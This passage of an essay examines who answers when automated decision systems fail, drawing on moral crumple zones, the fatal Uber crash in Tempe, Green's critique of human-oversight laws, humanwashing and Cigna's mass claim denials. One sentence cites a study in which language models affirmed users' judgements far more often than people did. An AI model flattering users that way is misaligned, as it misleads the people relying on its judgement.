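*Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, found their documentation uneven and recommends letting communities correct or dispute the entries about them. For the family screening tool, a record of participation could list each concern that parents raised, the county's response and the date of any change, with space for parents to say whether the county had understood them. It would also show when nothing had changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may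 tire people out, so the county should not call another meeting if it can no longer change any decisions.

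## Deciding who answers when the process fails

When a screening tool wrongly flags a family, the family needs somebody to explain the mistake, correct it and perhaps pay for the harm. Naming one responsible person makes this easier, because the family knows whom to hold to account. But the named person is usually the one closest to the decision, such as the caseworker who saw the score. Blaming the caseworker can shield the people who designed the tool, bought it or allowed only ten minutes for each family.

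### The driver in Tempe

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American certification rules also encourage a focus on the pilot. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes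 wrong, the failure is considered the pilot's.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

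On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, in case the alarm was false. Vasquez heard a warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

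Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, but her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

The legal results were uneven. Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). In a letter, county attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

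The safety investigation spread the blame more widely. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light oversight. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber.

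Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she could have prevented the death by watching the road, which makes her more blameworthy than a pilot who tried to save an aircraft and made the wrong move. Elish's idea fits the overall result better, since several parties contributed to the death but only the person with the least influence over the system was convicted of a crime.

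### Rules that expect too much of reviewers

Laws can create moral crumple zones by requiring oversight that people cannot provide. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some relied on a person's discretion to override the software, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

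Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. In the research Green cites, people often overrode algorithms in ways that made decisions worse, explanations could increase their trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persisted after training.

The second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is useless if it changes none.

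Oversight can also move blame downwards. After facial recognition software led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the software companies blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use and sell the system.

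The first objection is too strong as a general rule. Physicians in experiments often missed the AI's errors, but some other reviewers, such as those checking court papers, did much better. The second objection does not depend on the first. Even a perfect reviewer cannot make a system that should not exist acceptable to use, and having one may make the system harder to oppose.

Green would make an agency justify an algorithm before using it, in a written report showing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it. Green would forbid some uses. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on its reliability and on how much the decision needs individual judgement.

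| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would test the combination in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would also plan how to monitor them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's approval.

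Requiring councillors to approve an AI system puts responsibility on people who can refuse to buy it. But their approval can become a formality if they receive a 300-page report the night before they vote. The evidence they relied on also goes out of date, so an approval should expire when the system or its users change substantially.

The main reply to Green is that individual review has purposes besides accuracy. Advance approval is based on a system's likely effects on thousands of people, so it cannot take into account that one mother missed an appointment because her son was in hospital. Even if the system is usually right, she may reasonably want to explain her reasons to someone with the power to act on them. Individual review serves her dignity as well as her right to appeal.

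Green accepts much of this, acknowledging that some decisions need human judgement and that people must be able to challenge them, and opposes simply removing human oversight. The two approaches can work together if the agency's leaders answer for using the system and the appeal officer answers for hearing the mother fairly. The officer also has an easier task than someone watching a stream of outputs for errors, because the mother can point out what the system missed.

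### The loop as a selling point

A company can advertise human review without showing that it works. Wilson and colleagues call this *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

They object particularly to the word "loop". In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller moves the robot, and the sensors measure the result. A person can join that loop. A loan decision usually has no such loop, because the information comes from many places and the result does not routinely return to them. In ordinary speech, being "kept in the loop" only means being told. A bank could therefore claim to have a human in the loop when a manager merely receives a copy of each decision.

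The law can give companies a reason to mention that a person was involved without saying what that person did. For example, Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps to train the system or to make its decisions, and what evidence there is that the person has any effect. Those questions are more useful than a ban on the "human in the loop" metaphor, because a bank that stopped using it could make the same empty promise about "human oversight".

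In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as between reviewer and machine. Reviewers need to talk to colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. A confident risk score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for a second opinion. A chatbot that agrees too readily may also make people less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

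This argument is theoretical, and Banks does not test whether more conversation raises the catch rate. But it affects who is to blame when a review fails. A manager weakens the review by putting reviewers in separate rooms, giving them no contact with the developers and measuring only their speed, even if every reviewer is well trained.

### A signature in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PXDX to check claims against the tests and treatments it considered acceptable for each diagnosis. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the system let company doctors reject claims without opening the patients' files. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to reject 50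 claims at a time.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 78 doctors over the two months. No individual doctor could have made up that time by being more conscientious, but Cigna could have hired more doctors, sent them fewer claims or stopped presenting the refusals as medical reviews.

The average shows how little checking took place, but not how many refusals were wrong. A simple rule may be right to refuse a claim if the plan does not cover that test for that diagnosis. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In court it has argued that the plaintiffs misunderstand how PXDX works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim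 denial lawsuit*.

Cigna also stood to gain when patients did not challenge refusals. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal (Consumer Action, *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*, 2023). At $200 each, 300,000 refused claims would total $60 million before appeals, although some were presumably not payable anyway. Patients may therefore appeal rarely because it is too much trouble, not because the decisions are sound.

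Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). Claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and competed unfairly could proceed, because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). A company's promise of human review can therefore help patients sue it.

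The case is moving slowly. Another plaintiff withdrew in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, leaving two of the six who were in the case at the time of the 2025 ruling. Later that month, in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides agreed to ask the court for more time. By then, more than three years after the patients sued, the court had not decided whether the two plaintiffs could represent other patients or whether the reviews were unlawful.

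### A reading list that nobody checked

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. Most of the invented titles carried the names of well-known authors. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list and not checked it. King Features, a company that sells articles to newspapers, supplied the supplement, and the Sun-Times distributed it without a newsroom review.

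The writer accepted the blame, and King Features stopped working with him. He had the clearest duty to check, since he knew how he had made the list. But King Features and the newspaper could each have had an editor look up the titles, which would have taken half an hour at two minutes a book.

Each company could treat the material as somebody else's finished work. Cigna's doctors at least signed the refusals, but nobody at the newspaper had the job of approving the list. Readers had bought the Sun-Times and could not be expected to know who had supplied its supplement, so the right place to complain was the newspaper, which could then take the matter up with King Features.

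### Matching duties to what people could do

Organisations should divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and recommend assigning tasks explicitly to everyone involved. One way to do this is to list four things for each person or organisation:

- **Knowledge:** what they know about the risk, or could find out at reasonable cost
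- **Power:** what they can change or stop
- **Time:** how long they have to use that power
- **Gain:** what they receive if the process goes ahead.

Someone who knows about a risk and has the power and time to prevent the harm should have a duty to do so. Someone who knows about the risk but cannot remove it should have to warn those who can. Someone who has the power to act but knows little about the risk should have to investigate. Who pays for the precautions and compensates the victims should depend partly on who gains, since the organisation that keeps the savings should not leave the losses with others.

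The table applies this to the Tempe crash, using the NTSB's findings.

| | Knowledge | Power | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vasquez** | Had learned the system's limits and driven the route 73 times | Could steer and brake, but not change the software or staffing | Under two seconds to start braking hard after a curve | Wages |
| **Uber's test division** | Trained drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules | Controlled the software, the staffing and the use of the car's other safety systems | Months | More cars on the road and more test data |
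| **Arizona** | Knew companies were testing such cars, but did not ask for safety plans | Could set conditions or suspend testing | More than two years | The prospect of a new industry |

Vasquez's duty was to watch the road and put her phone away. She had the knowledge and power to do both, so it was fair to make her answer for failing to do so, but not for software that could not anticipate a person crossing in the middle of a block.

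Uber had more duties because it had more choices about how to run the tests. In autumn 2017 it cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

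The changes Uber made after the crash show how much power it had. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking on and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. Hindsight made these steps more obvious, but Uber already knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks and that drivers used their phones. Its duties before the crash should have included keeping a backup brake working and regularly checking that drivers were paying attention.

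Arizona could have required a safety plan before allowing Uber's tests, as the NTSB later recommended. Its duty was weaker than Uber's because it knew less about the cars, but it could have asked Uber for more information about them.

The table is most useful before launch, when an organisation can still change a row. If a reviewer has a duty but not enough time for it, the organisation should provide more time or move the duty to someone else. Reviewers should see their own row and be able to dispute it. If a reviewer reports in writing that the queue is too long and a manager leaves it unchanged, the manager should answer for errors caused by rushing. The table does not produce percentages of blame, and a court may weigh the same facts differently.

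### Who should answer first

The person harmed should not have to work all this out, so the law or a contract can name the party that must respond first. The four main options have different effects.

| Who answers | Speed | Cost | Contestability | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named reviewer** | Quick, because there is a name to contact | Cheap for the organisation, but the reviewer may be unable to pay compensation | Good only if the reviewer can change the result | The reviewer becomes cautious, but the employer has little reason to fix the system |
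| **Deployer** | Fairly quick, because it holds the case records | It needs complaints staff and insurance | Good, because it can reverse its own decision | It has a reason to buy carefully and staff the review properly |
| **Developer** | Slow if the victim must prove a fault in the software | Expert evidence is expensive | Poor, because it usually cannot reverse the decision | It has a reason to fix the fault for every customer |
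| **Shared liability** | Quick if the victim can claim the full amount from any one party, slow if each share needs proof | The parties may spend heavily on arguing among themselves | Good if there is a single place to complain | Everyone has a reason to take care, but each may rely on the others |

The incentives matter most when a precaution costs money. Suppose a second employee in each test car costs $60,000 a year and prevents an average of $100,000 in harm. A company that pays for the harm saves $40,000 by hiring the employee. If the driver and the victims bear the cost of the harm instead, the company saves $60,000 by not hiring the employee. The driver cannot add a second employee, because drivers do not decide staffing.

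For most processes, the deployer should answer first and then recover money from anyone else at fault. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 200 people because of a fault in its scoring tool, and they lose £500 each. The lender reconsiders their applications and pays them a total of £100,000 within 30 days, without waiting to resolve any dispute with the tool's developer. If the developer had known about the fault and hidden it, the lender could then recover most of the money from the developer.

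This arrangement works badly if the deployer is too small to pay or the developer refuses any liability in its contract. Insurance can solve the first problem. For the second, the law could let victims claim directly from the developer as well, and require the developer to give them the technical records they need.

The refusal letter can still name a reviewer who will explain the decision and reconsider it, while the lender remains liable for the system. The reviewer should face discipline for inventing a reason or ignoring a file they had time to read, but not for missing an error that the lender's own tests showed most reviewers would miss.
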